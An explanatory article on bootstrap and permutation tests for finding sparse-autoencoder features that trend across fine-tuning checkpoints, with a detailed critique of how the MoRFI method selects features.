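# Bootstrap tests for feature trends across training checkpoints

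## What does it mean for a feature to trend across checkpoints?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output, and one branch studies how this changes as a language model is trained. Researchers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, run the same text through each copy, and look for internal signals that grow or fade as training continues or as the training data changes. The signals often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of many learned directions, with only a few active at a time. Each direction, together with its activation, is a feature.

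An SAE for a mid-sized language model has tens of thousands of features, while a typical study has only a handful of checkpoints. Some features will therefore seem to rise or fall steadily even though training had no effect on them. Bootstrap tests, which repeat an analysis on randomly resampled data, are one way to look for credible trends.

### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret, and the usual explanation is superposition: the model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An SAE spreads them out again. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), it computes

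$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand formula, the encoder, multiplies the model's vector $\mathbf{h}$, of length $d$, by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function $f$. The result $\mathbf{z}$ has length $m$, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and its entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The right-hand formula, the decoder, approximates the original vector as $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for feature $i$, which the decoder scales by $z_i$.

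Training rewards the SAE for accurate reconstruction and for leaving most of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU leaves small positive values unchanged (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), so designers add a further constraint on sparsity. Another design keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

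The encoder gives one activation per feature per token, but a study of trends usually needs one per prompt. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) averages over a prompt's tokens, excluding the start-of-text marker. If a feature has activation 6 on one of twenty averaged tokens and 0 on the rest, its activation on the prompt is 0.3. This average depends on both how often the feature fires and how strongly, so a trend in it could come from either.

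### Four dimensions of data, and one trajectory per feature

*MoRFI*, the main example below, is a method for finding features that change steadily as training conditions change. Dimakopoulos and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower dataset, teaches it new facts. They built seven equal-sized data mixtures from questions such as where a given place is located, with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the facts new to the model. They trained on each mixture for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs (passes through the data), and also with an early stop at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked. The 20-epoch model was trained separately, not continued from the 10-epoch one.

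That makes 42 checkpoints for each base model. The team ran 10,461 prompts through every checkpoint and recorded the SAE's activations at the middle layer. The data form a four-way table, with one entry $A_{t,p,i,n}$ for each training length $t$, mixture $p$, feature $i$ and prompt $n$. For Llama, whose SAE has 32,768 features, the table has about 14.4 billion entries.

Averaging makes it readable. The mean over prompts leaves 42 numbers per feature, and the mean over the six training lengths then leaves seven:

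$$x_i(p) = \frac{1}{6 \times 10{,}461}\sum_{t}\sum_{n} A_{t,p,i,n}.$$

Those seven numbers, listed in order of mixture, are the feature's trajectory. Averaging over the mixtures instead gives a trajectory of six numbers, in order of training length. The same SAE, trained beforehand, is used for all 42 checkpoints, so feature 10,007 is the same direction in each. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes a study that instead trained a new SAE at every checkpoint, which requires matching features between one SAE and the next.

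Here are three invented trajectories over the seven mixtures.

| Feature | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 | +0.27 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.39 | +0.27 |

Feature A rises at every step, B is flat and C is erratic. But A and C have exactly the same change from the first model to the last, so you couldn't tell them apart by comparing only those two models. Much work on fine-tuning compares just two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for instance, reports that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on unrelated web text, and that researchers can identify the topic from the shift. Comparing two models is enough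 to show that something changed, but you need the conditions in between to tell whether it changed in step with the training variable.

One simple way to measure steadiness is to compare every pair of mixtures and check whether the feature is higher at the later one. Seven mixtures make 21 pairs. For A, all 21 rise. For B, 7 rise, 7 fall and 7 are ties. For C, 14 rise and 7 fall, which could be a weak upward trend or no trend at all.

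### What "by chance" means

Deciding between those two readings of feature C requires a few terms from statistics. The null hypothesis is the assumption a researcher tests, here that the training variable has no effect on the feature. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, gives essentially this definition and warns against treating the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 for a feature does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that training changed it.

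The backwards reading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found it and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

Calculating a p-value assumes much more than the null hypothesis. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions without showing which one failed. One of those assumptions is that nobody picked the result because its p-value was small. Searching 30,000 features for the best trends breaks that assumption by design.

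The standard error instead measures the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Another set of prompts would give a slightly different mean activation for a feature, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those means over many such sets. For a simple average of $n$ independent values with standard deviation $s$, it is about $s/\sqrt{n}$. If a feature's activation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its mean over 10,461 prompts is about 0.005. The jumps of around 0.2 in feature C are some forty times larger, so the choice of prompts cannot plausibly explain them. Chance differences between the training runs, such as the random order in which each model saw its data, might explain them.

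Observations are exchangeable if shuffling their order would leave their joint distribution unchanged. If the mixture has no effect on feature C, and the models differ only through independent random variation in training, then the feature's seven values were equally likely to come in any order. Exchangeability is a much less safe assumption for successive checkpoints from a single run, because each starts from the weights of the one before, so neighbours tend to resemble each other.

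### The bootstrap on five numbers

Take a feature whose activations on five prompts are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11. Their mean is 5. How far might that mean have been from 5 with five other prompts? New prompts would settle it, but the bootstrap makes do with the old ones by treating the observed sample as a stand-in for the population it came from:

1. Draw five numbers at random from the five observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. One such draw is 3, 11, 3, 6, 4.
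2. Compute the statistic of interest on this new dataset, the bootstrap replicate. Here the mean is 5.4.
3. Repeat many times. The draw 1, 4, 4, 1, 6 gives 3.2, and 11, 6, 11, 3, 4 gives 7.0.
4. Take the standard deviation of all these means. It estimates the standard error.

Five numbers give $5^5 = 3{,}125$ equally likely draws, so the bootstrap standard error can be computed exactly. It is 1.52, while the usual formula gives 1.70. Hesterberg (2014) explains the gap in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. The bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, a shortfall that is negligible for ten thousand prompts and about 11 per cent for five. He recommends 10,000 replicates for routine work, but more replicates only reduce the noise from random drawing. They still centre on the observed mean of 5, whatever the true mean is, and they can't correct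 for a small or unlucky sample.

### The permutation test on the same numbers

A permutation test needs something to shuffle, and a single mean offers nothing. So suppose that the values 1 and 3 came from a model trained only on known facts, and that 4, 6 and 11 came from a model trained only on unknown ones, each on different prompts. The group means are 2 and 7, a difference of 5. Under the null hypothesis the labels "known" and "unknown" are arbitrary, and any two of the five numbers could have carried the first label. There are ten ways to choose them:

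| Pair labelled "known" | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 (observed) | 5.00 |
| 1, 4 | 4.17 |
| 1, 6 | 2.50 |
| 3, 4 | 2.50 |
| 3, 6 | 0.83 |
| 4, 6 | 0.00 |
| 1, 11 | −1.67 |
| 3, 11 | −3.33 |
| 4, 11 | −4.17 |
| 6, 11 | −5.83 |

The ten differences average zero, as they must when the labels carry no information. Only one of them is as large as 5, so the one-sided p-value, which counts only increases, is 1/10. This is the smallest possible p-value, because two observations against three allow only ten arrangements. The data therefore miss the conventional threshold of 0.05 even though the two groups do not overlap. For larger datasets with too many arrangements to list, researchers shuffle the labels at random thousands of times and count the observed arrangement as one of the shuffles, which keeps the p-value above zero.

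We can now bootstrap the same difference by drawing two numbers with replacement from the first group and three from the second. The difference is positive in all 108 equally likely draws, ranging from 1 to 10. This result alone could easily mislead a researcher into thinking the effect is certain. The bootstrap keeps each number in its own group, so any separation in the data, by luck or otherwise, carries over into every replicate. It estimates how much the difference would vary across new samples, while the permutation test shows what differences would look like if there were no effect.

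The two methods can agree. Hesterberg applies both to a student's record of television advertising, which covers ten half-hours of basic cable channels and ten of extended ones. The basic channels carried 2.34 more minutes of advertisements per half-hour. The bootstrap differences centred on 2.34, with a standard error of 0.76. The shuffled differences centred on zero and reached 2.34 in about 0.5 per cent of shuffles.

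A bootstrap over prompts redraws the prompts and recomputes all seven of a feature's means, while a permutation test keeps the means fixed and shuffles the mixture labels. Seven distinct values have 5,040 possible orders, and only one has all 21 pairs rising, so feature A has a one-sided p-value of 1/5,040, or about 0.0002. Feature C has 14 rising pairs, and 961 of the 5,040 orders have at least that many, so its p-value is 0.19. Shuffled labels would produce an upward tendency at least as strong as feature C's about one time in five.

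### Thirty thousand trajectories

Feature A would be convincing if it were the only feature anyone had looked at. But if a study tracked 30,000 features that the mixture did not affect, and their values were exchangeable, about six would rise at every step over seven mixtures by chance. Over six training lengths, which have only 720 possible orders, about 42 would. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar want researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored as well as the p-values they obtained.

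*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known neuroscience example from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions on display, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of regions it tested. The paper then demonstrates a similar failure in an untrained language model with random weights. Without a correction, some of the model's internal components correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive or negative. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove those correlations, and the greater concern is effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a random network.

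Like the dead salmon fMRI study, a study of checkpoints runs many tests at once, and it also has very few observations for each test. If it follows 30,000 features over six or seven checkpoints, it needs to determine which trends are stronger than chance would produce.

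## How does MoRFI use the bootstrap to select trending features?

MoRFI, short for Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification, narrows tens of thousands of features to a few hundred. It repeats one selection procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of prompts and keeps only the features selected every time. "Monotonic" means that a feature's trajectory only rises or only falls. Dimakopoulos and colleagues posted the method in April 2026, and a revised version of the paper is in the programme of that year's Conference on Language Modeling.

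### Known and unknown facts

The team fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short factual questions about Wikidata entries. It has 81,700 questions for training, 10,461 for development (used to make choices along the way) and 10,481 for a final test.

Whether a fact counts as unknown depends on the model, so the same fact can be unknown to Llama and known to Gemma. Before any fine-tuning, the team put each question to the base model ten times, each time after a different random set of four worked examples. Each time, they recorded the model's most likely answer and another 16 answers drawn at random, which gave 170 answers per question. They then used the share of correct answers to sort the questions into known and unknown. An unknown fact is one that the model failed to produce under these conditions,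 though the model might still hold it in some form.

More unknown facts in the training data made the models worse at answering other questions. Llama got 33.3 per cent of the development questions right after fine-tuning on known facts alone, and 17.8 per cent after fine-tuning on unknown facts alone. Gemma went from 36.0 to 19.1 per cent and Mistral from 31.9 to 15.7.

Fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights, using batches of 128 examples. The team chose one learning rate per base model so that training on all seven mixtures would converge within 50 epochs. The SAEs are publicly available and have 32,768 features for Gemma and Llama, and 65,536 for Mistral. The development questions served as the prompts.

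### Resampling the questions

The selection procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, starts from the four-way table of activations $A_{t,p,i,n}$. It can search for trends over either the share of unknown facts or training length. The steps below are for the share of unknown facts.

In each of $R = 1{,}000$ replicates, the procedure draws 10,461 questions with replacement from the 10,461 available. A replicate contains about 6,600 different questions on average, many of them more than once. If $n^*_{r,1}, n^*_{r,2}, \ldots$ are the questions in replicate $r$, the trajectory of feature $i$ in that replicate is

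$$x^*_{r,i}(p) = \frac{1}{6 \times 10{,}461}\sum_{t}\sum_{m=1}^{10{,}461} A_{t,p,i,n^*_{r,m}}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a trajectory with the drawn questions in place of the original ones.

In each replicate, all 42 checkpoints get the same draw of questions. Suppose a feature's activations on three questions are 0, 2 and 10 in one model and 1, 3 and 11 in another, so the feature is higher by 1 on every question in the second model. If both models get the same draw, the difference between their means is exactly 1 in every replicate. With separate draws, it could be anywhere from −9 to 11, because one model might get the third question three times while the other gets the first question three times. Sharing the draw removes this noise, so trajectories vary much less from replicate to replicate.

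Because Algorithm 1 averages over training lengths, it can't distinguish some patterns that would suggest quite different things about when a change happens. For example, if a feature is flat across the mixtures at five of the six training lengths and climbs steadily by 0.6 in the models trained for 50 epochs, its averaged trajectory climbs by 0.1. It would also climb by 0.1 if the feature climbed by 0.1 at every length.

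### Two measures of a steady rise

MoRFI then tests every trajectory in the replicate for a trend, using two statistics that depend only on the order of the values. We can illustrate them by swapping feature A's values at 25 and 50 per cent in the earlier table of invented trajectories, which puts two neighbouring values out of order.

| Mixture | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
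| Mean activation | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranks follow the order of the mixtures. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j} d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $d_j$ is the difference between the rank of the $j$-th value and $j$ itself. It runs from −1 for a perfect fall to 1 for a perfect rise. Here the differences are 1 and −1 for the swapped pair and zero elsewhere, so $\rho = 1 - 12/336 = 0.964$. Since only ranks count, it makes no difference that the mixtures are unevenly spaced, or that one step in the trajectory is much larger than another.

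The Mann-Kendall test uses the comparison of pairs from the previous section. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, gives its statistic as

$$S = \sum_{k<j} \operatorname{sgn}(x_j - x_k),$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive difference, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. $S$ is therefore the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs. In the example 20 of the 21 pairs rise and one falls, so $S = 19$. Dividing by the number of pairs gives Kendall's $\tau$, here $19/21 = 0.905$, which like $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1.

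A feature passes as rising if both statistics are positive and both p-values are below 0.05, and as falling if both are negative and both p-values are below 0.05. There are two common ways to get those p-values. One is an approximation for large samples. For Spearman's correlation it converts $\rho$ into

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For Mann-Kendall without ties, it divides $S - 1$ (for positive $S$) by the standard deviation that $S$ would have if there were no trend, the square root of $n(n-1)(2n+5)/18$. In the example that gives $18/6.66 = 2.70$, to be compared with a normal distribution.

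The other way is to list every possible order of the seven values. Of the 5,040 orders, one is perfectly ascending and six differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours, so seven rise at least as steadily as the example. Another seven fall at least as steadily. The exact two-sided p-value for both tests is therefore $14/5{,}040$, or 0.0028.

| Test | Statistic | Approximate p-value | Exact p-value |
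|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | $\rho = 0.964$ | 0.00045 | 0.0028 |
| Mann-Kendall | $S = 19$, $\tau = 0.905$ | 0.0069 | 0.0028 |

With seven points, the approximate Spearman p-value is too small by a factor of six, and the approximate Mann-Kendall p-value is too large by a factor of about two and a half. For a perfectly ordered trajectory, the formula for $t$ divides by zero and the approximate Spearman p-value is zero, while the exact one is 0.0004. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, describes the default Spearman p-value as accurate only for more than 500 observations and recommends a permutation test for small samples. In its example with six pairs of values, the approximate p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. For Mann-Kendall, PNNL recommends looking up the exact probability in a table when there are ten or fewer observations.

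Dimakopoulos and colleagues list the two tests without specifying how they calculate the p-values. Exact and approximate calculations give the same result here, as long as the tests are two-sided and the seven values are distinct. A trajectory with three pairs out of order passes the Mann-Kendall test (p = 0.030 exact, 0.036 approximate), and one with four fails (0.069 and 0.072). In Spearman's test, a correlation of 0.786 passes by either calculation, and the next lower possible value, 0.75, fails.

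Every feature that passes the Mann-Kendall test also passes the Spearman test, so using both is no stricter than using Mann-Kendall alone. Seven values with three pairs out of order have a rank correlation of at least 0.786, which meets Spearman's threshold. The minimum occurs when one value moves three places, as in the order 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. For rising features, the trend filter therefore requires only that at most three of the 21 pairs fall. With six training lengths, at most one of 15 pairs may fall, and Spearman's test is again redundant.

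Under this rule, feature A and its version with two swapped neighbours both pass. The erratic feature C fails because seven of its pairs fall. A feature that never fires on the questions has a constant trajectory of zeros, for which rank correlation is undefined. SciPy's function then returns "not a number", which is never below 0.05, so such a feature would drop out automatically.

### From 1,000 shortlists to one list

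A tiny trend can be perfectly steady. A feature that climbs from 0.0001 to 0.0007 without a single step down passes as easily as feature A, but it is unlikely to matter much to the model. MoRFI therefore also ranks the passing features by their change from one end of the trajectory to the other,

$$\delta^*_{r,i} = x^*_{r,i}(100\%) - x^*_{r,i}(0\%).$$

In each bootstrap replicate, MoRFI keeps the $K = 1{,}000$ features with the largest rise and, separately, the $K$ with the largest fall (top-K selection). The number of replicates is also 1,000, but this is a coincidence.

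After all the replicates, MoRFI counts how many of the 1,000 shortlists each feature appears on and divides by 1,000 to get its selection frequency. This measures how much a feature's selection depends on the particular questions drawn. MoRFI keeps only features with a frequency of 1, meaning they appear on every shortlist.

This invented example has four replicates and $K = 2$. Each entry is a feature's change from the first checkpoint to the last, and bold marks the two features on each shortlist.

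| Feature | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Replicate 3 | Replicate 4 | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | **+0.27** | **+0.26** | **+0.28** | **+0.27** | 1 |
| F | **+0.31** | fails trend tests | **+0.33** | **+0.30** | 0.75 |
| G | +0.24 | **+0.25** | +0.25 | +0.22 | 0.25 |
| H | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0 |

Only E is selected. F changes more than E, but in one replicate too many of its pairs are out of order. G and H pass the trend tests in every replicate, but their changes are too small. G's change is too small only relative to those of other features. With $K = 3$, G would have been on every shortlist and its frequency would have been 1. The final list therefore depends on $K$ as well as on the features' own behaviour. A $K$ of 1,000 covers 3.1 per cent of the features for Llama and Gemma but only 1.5 per cent for Mistral.

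### How many features survive

For the share of unknown facts, between 160 and 713 features per model and direction appeared on every shortlist. Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared each of these sets with a much simpler selection, which ranks features by the difference in mean activation between the model trained only on known facts and the model trained only on unknown ones. They took the same number of features from the top of this ranking and counted how many were in both sets.

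| Base model | Trend | Features kept | Share of all features | Also in the simple selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | rising | 160 | 0.5% | 28 (18%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | falling | 261 | 0.8% | 65 (25%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | rising | 713 | 2.2% | 293 (41%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | falling | 463 | 1.4% | 172 (37%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | rising | 642 | 1.0% | 199 (31%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | falling | 611 | 0.9% | 198 (32%) |

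Surprisingly, MoRFI rejected 132 of the 160 Llama features that rose most between the two extreme models. These features most likely failed the trend tests in at least one replicate. The limit of 1,000 features per shortlist probably didn't exclude them, because features with such large changes should easily make the list whenever they pass the tests. If they did fail, most of the largest differences between the two extreme models do not reflect a steady trend across the mixtures in between, at least by MoRFI's strict standard.

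For Llama, the counts come from over 65,000 tests per replicate, two for each feature, all at the 0.05 level. MoRFI does not correct for multiple comparisons, according to a footnote. It treats the selected features as candidates and relies on two checks to filter out false positives: stability across replicates, and later steering experiments that compare the candidates with non-trending features. Stability can filter out only some of them, because every replicate reuses the same 42 trained models, along with any accidents in their training.

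A separate procedure, Algorithm 3, picks the non-trending features for that comparison. It applies the same two tests to the ordinary means, without resampling, and excludes every feature that passes both in either direction. It then takes the ten remaining features with the smallest change from end to end. A feature that never fires on the questions has a change of exactly zero, so it is among the first selected. If an SAE has ten such features, which seems likely when all the prompts are short factual questions, the entire control group could consist of features that never fire on these prompts, which would make it a poor match for candidates that fire regularly.

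The team also ran the selection along the other axis, training length. They put more weight on the results for the share of unknown facts, because longer training can change a model in other ways, such as overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones). Four Llama features appear in their tables of the most effective features for both axes, which they take as a sign that the two selections pick up a shared signal. But all four trend in opposite directions on the two axes. Features 27191, 30382 and 2378 rise with the share of unknown facts and fall with training length, while feature 31426 does the reverse.

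This is hard to explain if the features merely track the loss of accuracy. That loss grows with both the share of unknown facts and the length of training, so such features should move in the same direction on both axes. One possible explanation is that the trajectories for training length average over all seven mixtures, including the one with only known facts, and so partly reflect the effects of long training regardless of the data. In Mistral, some of the features that the two axes share move in the same direction on both, while others move in opposite directions.

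### Choices the paper leaves open

The pseudocode leaves out several details needed to repeat the selection. The most important is probably the random seed, which fixes the order of the training examples and other chance elements of a run. The team trained the 20-epoch model separately from the 10-epoch one but does not report whether the two runs shared a seed. If they did, the 20-epoch run would have passed through the 10-epoch model, apart from small numerical differences, because the learning rate was constant. The models for the five fixed lengths would then be a single training run per mixture, saved at five points, and a chance effect early in that run could affect all of them. If every model had its own seed, averaging over the six training lengths would shrink independent chance differences between runs by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six, so the same trajectory would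 be considerably stronger evidence.

The position of the early-stopped models in the order is also uncertain. Training stopped where accuracy peaked, which may be at a different epoch for each mixture. Their value on the training-length axis would then be an average over models trained for different numbers of epochs, and if some peaked after epoch 10, that value may not belong first. Only one of 15 pairs is allowed to be out of order, so moving a single value can decide whether a feature passes.

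The paper also leaves unclear what happens when fewer than 1,000 features pass the trend tests in a replicate. As defined in the paper, the top-K operation always returns exactly $K$ features. If only 700 passed, the other 300 places would go to features that had failed, unless the code removes them afterwards. If all the failed features had the same placeholder value, a sorting routine might pick the same 300 in every replicate, giving them a perfect selection frequency. Some evidence suggests that this did not happen. Dimakopoulos and colleagues report that every feature MoRFI selected changed in the expected direction between the two extreme models, whereas features that had only filled empty places should have changed in the wrong direction about half the time.

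## What does a bootstrap selection frequency measure?

Dimakopoulos and colleagues describe the selection frequency as the probability that a feature ranks among the top K. That is fair if the probability is over new samples of questions put to the same 42 checkpoints.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, define a variable's selection probability as the chance that a procedure selects it when run on a random dataset, and treat this as the basic quantity for methods of this kind. Running the procedure once on a single dataset shows only whether each variable is selected, while repeating it on resampled datasets gives the fraction of them in which each variable is selected.

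Suppose a feature always passes the trend tests and makes the shortlist whenever its rise exceeds 0.10. Its average rise over every question the team could have asked is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.01 for a sample of 10,461 questions. The feature would make the shortlist in about 98 per cent of fresh samples of that size. But bootstrap replicates centre on the observed rise, which may differ from 0.12. If the observed rise were 0.11, the selection frequency would be about 0.84, and if it were 0.13, the frequency would be about 0.999. The selection frequency is therefore an estimate with its own sampling error.

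A feature can have a selection frequency of 1 even if unknown facts had no effect. If the team had trained every model on the same mixture and assigned the labels from 0 to 100 per cent at random, no feature could have a real trend. Some would still rise across the seven labels because training runs differ by chance. If those differences were large compared with the noise from the choice of questions, the same features would rise in every replicate, and any with a big enough rise would have a selection frequency of 1.

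A selection frequency of 1 does not mean that the trend is certainly real. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that the features they keep represent "a global, data-set wide shift caused by fine-tuning". The frequency supports the claim that the shift spans the data set, but it does not show whether the share of unknown facts or some accident of training caused it.

The frequency is not a p-value for the trend either, because its calculation doesn't assume that the mixtures have no effect. In the simple example above, the share of replicates in which the feature misses the shortlist approximates a p-value for a different null hypothesis, which is that the feature's rise in these particular models, averaged over all possible questions, is exactly 0.10.

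### One experiment, resampled 1,000 times

Dimakopoulos and colleagues justify not correcting for multiple comparisons partly by arguing that a feature that passes by chance in one replicate will not persist through selection. This is true of luck in the draw of a replicate, but not of luck already in the data, because all 1,000 replicates come from one experiment. The argument would be strong if the replicates were separate experiments, since a feature with a 3 per cent chance of passing by luck would pass two independent experiments 0.09 per cent of the time, and three almost never.

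Boos's *Introduction to the Bootstrap World* lists p-values "under a null hypothesis" as a use of the bootstrap separate from standard errors and confidence intervals. The resampling is different for p-values. Hall and Wilson (1991) state in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing* that a bootstrap test must resample in a way that reflects the null hypothesis, even if the data come from a population where that hypothesis is false.

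Their first example has 20 temperature readings with a mean of 454.6 degrees and a standard error of about 4. The null hypothesis is a true mean of 440, which is 14.6 degrees away. The correct test measures how far the bootstrap means fall from 454.6, which shows how much a mean varies when the null hypothesis is true. The 5 per cent threshold is 7.4, so the test clearly rejects 440. A careless test measures how far the bootstrap means fall from 440 instead. Because they centre on 454.6, they are all far from 440, so the threshold rises to 21.0 and the test does not reject 440.

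Hall and Wilson were concerned about power, because a bootstrap test whose replicates don't reflect the null hypothesis misses real effects. Treating MoRFI's frequencies as significance levels would instead produce false positives, because a trend that arose by chance reappears in many replicates. The null hypothesis here is about the mixtures, so a replicate that reflected it would have to break the link between models and mixtures, as a permutation test does.

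### The price of a perfect record

MoRFI requires a feature to appear on every shortlist, so adding bootstrap replicates makes the rule stricter, in addition to making estimates less noisy, as it usually does. If a feature has probability $s$ of making the shortlist in one replicate, it makes all $R$ shortlists with probability $s^R$.

| Chance per replicate | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 | Survives 10,000 |
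|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A feature with a 0.999 chance per replicate is very stable, yet it usually fails. Two researchers who ran the selection on identical activations with different random draws would agree on this feature only slightly more than half the time.

Strong features are less likely to be eliminated. If a feature's rise varies between replicates roughly like a normal distribution, it has an even chance of staying above the cut-off in all 1,000 replicates when the observed rise is 3.2 standard errors above the cut-off. For 10,000 replicates, the margin is 3.8 standard errors. In the earlier example, the observed rise would have to be at least 0.132 instead of 0.10. The list therefore shrinks quite slowly as replicates are added, but it never stabilizes, because with unlimited replicates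 every possible draw would eventually occur, including a single question repeated 10,461 times.

*Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) uses the same rule in regression. It applies the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to bootstrap replicates of a dataset and keeps only the variables selected in every replicate. Bach showed that, for a suitable penalty, the probability that the Lasso selects every relevant variable approaches 1 exponentially fast as the data grow, while the probability that it selects any given irrelevant variable stays strictly between 0 and 1. Irrelevant variables selected in some replicates are therefore missing from others, so the intersection removes them.

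Bach's upper bound on the probability of selecting the wrong set of variables, for $n$ observations and $m$ replicates, is

$$m A_1 e^{-A_2 n} + A_3\frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n}} + A_4\frac{\log m}{m},$$

where the $A$s are positive constants. The last term falls as replicates weed out irrelevant variables. The first rises with $m$, because every further replicate is another opportunity to lose a relevant one. In simulations with 2 to 256 replicates, more always seemed better, which Bach attributes to the loss of a relevant variable being too rare to show up.

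Bach's intersection works because irrelevant variables are selected in some bootstrap replicates and not in others. In MoRFI, a feature that trends because of an accident of training does not vary between replicates in this way, so intersecting the replicates would not reliably remove it.

### Why rare features disappear

Suppose a feature fires on only $k$ of the $N = 10{,}461$ questions, counting any question on which it fires in at least one checkpoint. A replicate misses all of them with probability

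$$\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-k}.$$

The feature's trajectory is then all zeros, so it fails the trend tests. The feature can be selected in all 1,000 replicates only if this never happens.

| Questions on which the feature fires | Absent from one replicate | Present in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | almost never |
| 3 | 5% | almost never |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 40% |
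| 10 | 0.005% | 96% |

The last column is an upper limit on the chance of selection, since the feature also has to keep its trend and its place in the ranking. If a feature fires equally strongly on 25 questions, a typical replicate draws those questions about 25 times in total, but the lowest total among 1,000 replicates would be about 11. That would cut the feature's rise by more than half, and MoRFI might reject the feature because of that one replicate.

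Ranking by mean activation puts rare features at a further disadvantage. If a feature's activation rises by 5 on each of ten questions and stays at zero on the rest, its mean rises by 0.005, so it ranks below a feature that rises by 0.01 on every question. This may suit a researcher looking for broad changes, but a feature specific to, say, one small country is unlikely to be selected even if training changed it dramatically.

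### Near-ties and the choice of K

Bootstrap selection frequencies are unreliable for features close to the shortlist's cut-off. If the true rise in the earlier example is exactly at the cut-off of 0.10, a fresh sample would put the feature on the shortlist half the time, so the correct selection probability is 0.5. The observed rise will be some random number $Z$ of standard errors above or below 0.10, and the bootstrap frequency will be $\Phi(Z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $Z$. This frequency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the standard error shrinks at the same rate as the distance between the observed rise and the cut-off.

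Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove a general version of this. The standard bootstrap recovers the distribution of a rank when the quantities being ranked are well separated, but not when some of them are tied or differ by about as much as the standard error. It also tends to understate the uncertainty in a rank. In one of their calculations, five items are truly tied, so each has an average rank of 3 with a variance of 2. If one item's estimate is a standard error too high, the bootstrap gives that item an average rank of 1.95 with a variance of 1.4.

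They propose drawing fewer observations than the dataset contains, which makes the replicates vary more. They tried this on 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, which a service for parents had ranked by the share of final-year exams that earned a credit. With the standard bootstrap, the 95 per cent interval for a school's rank averaged more than 14 places wide. With resamples about a third the size of the original data, the intervals were 58 per cent wider, and the widest covered 81 per cent of the possible ranks.

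MoRFI's strict rule offers some protection here. A feature exactly at the cut-off is selected in all 1,000 replicates only about one time in a thousand. But the rule also excludes most features somewhat above the cut-off.

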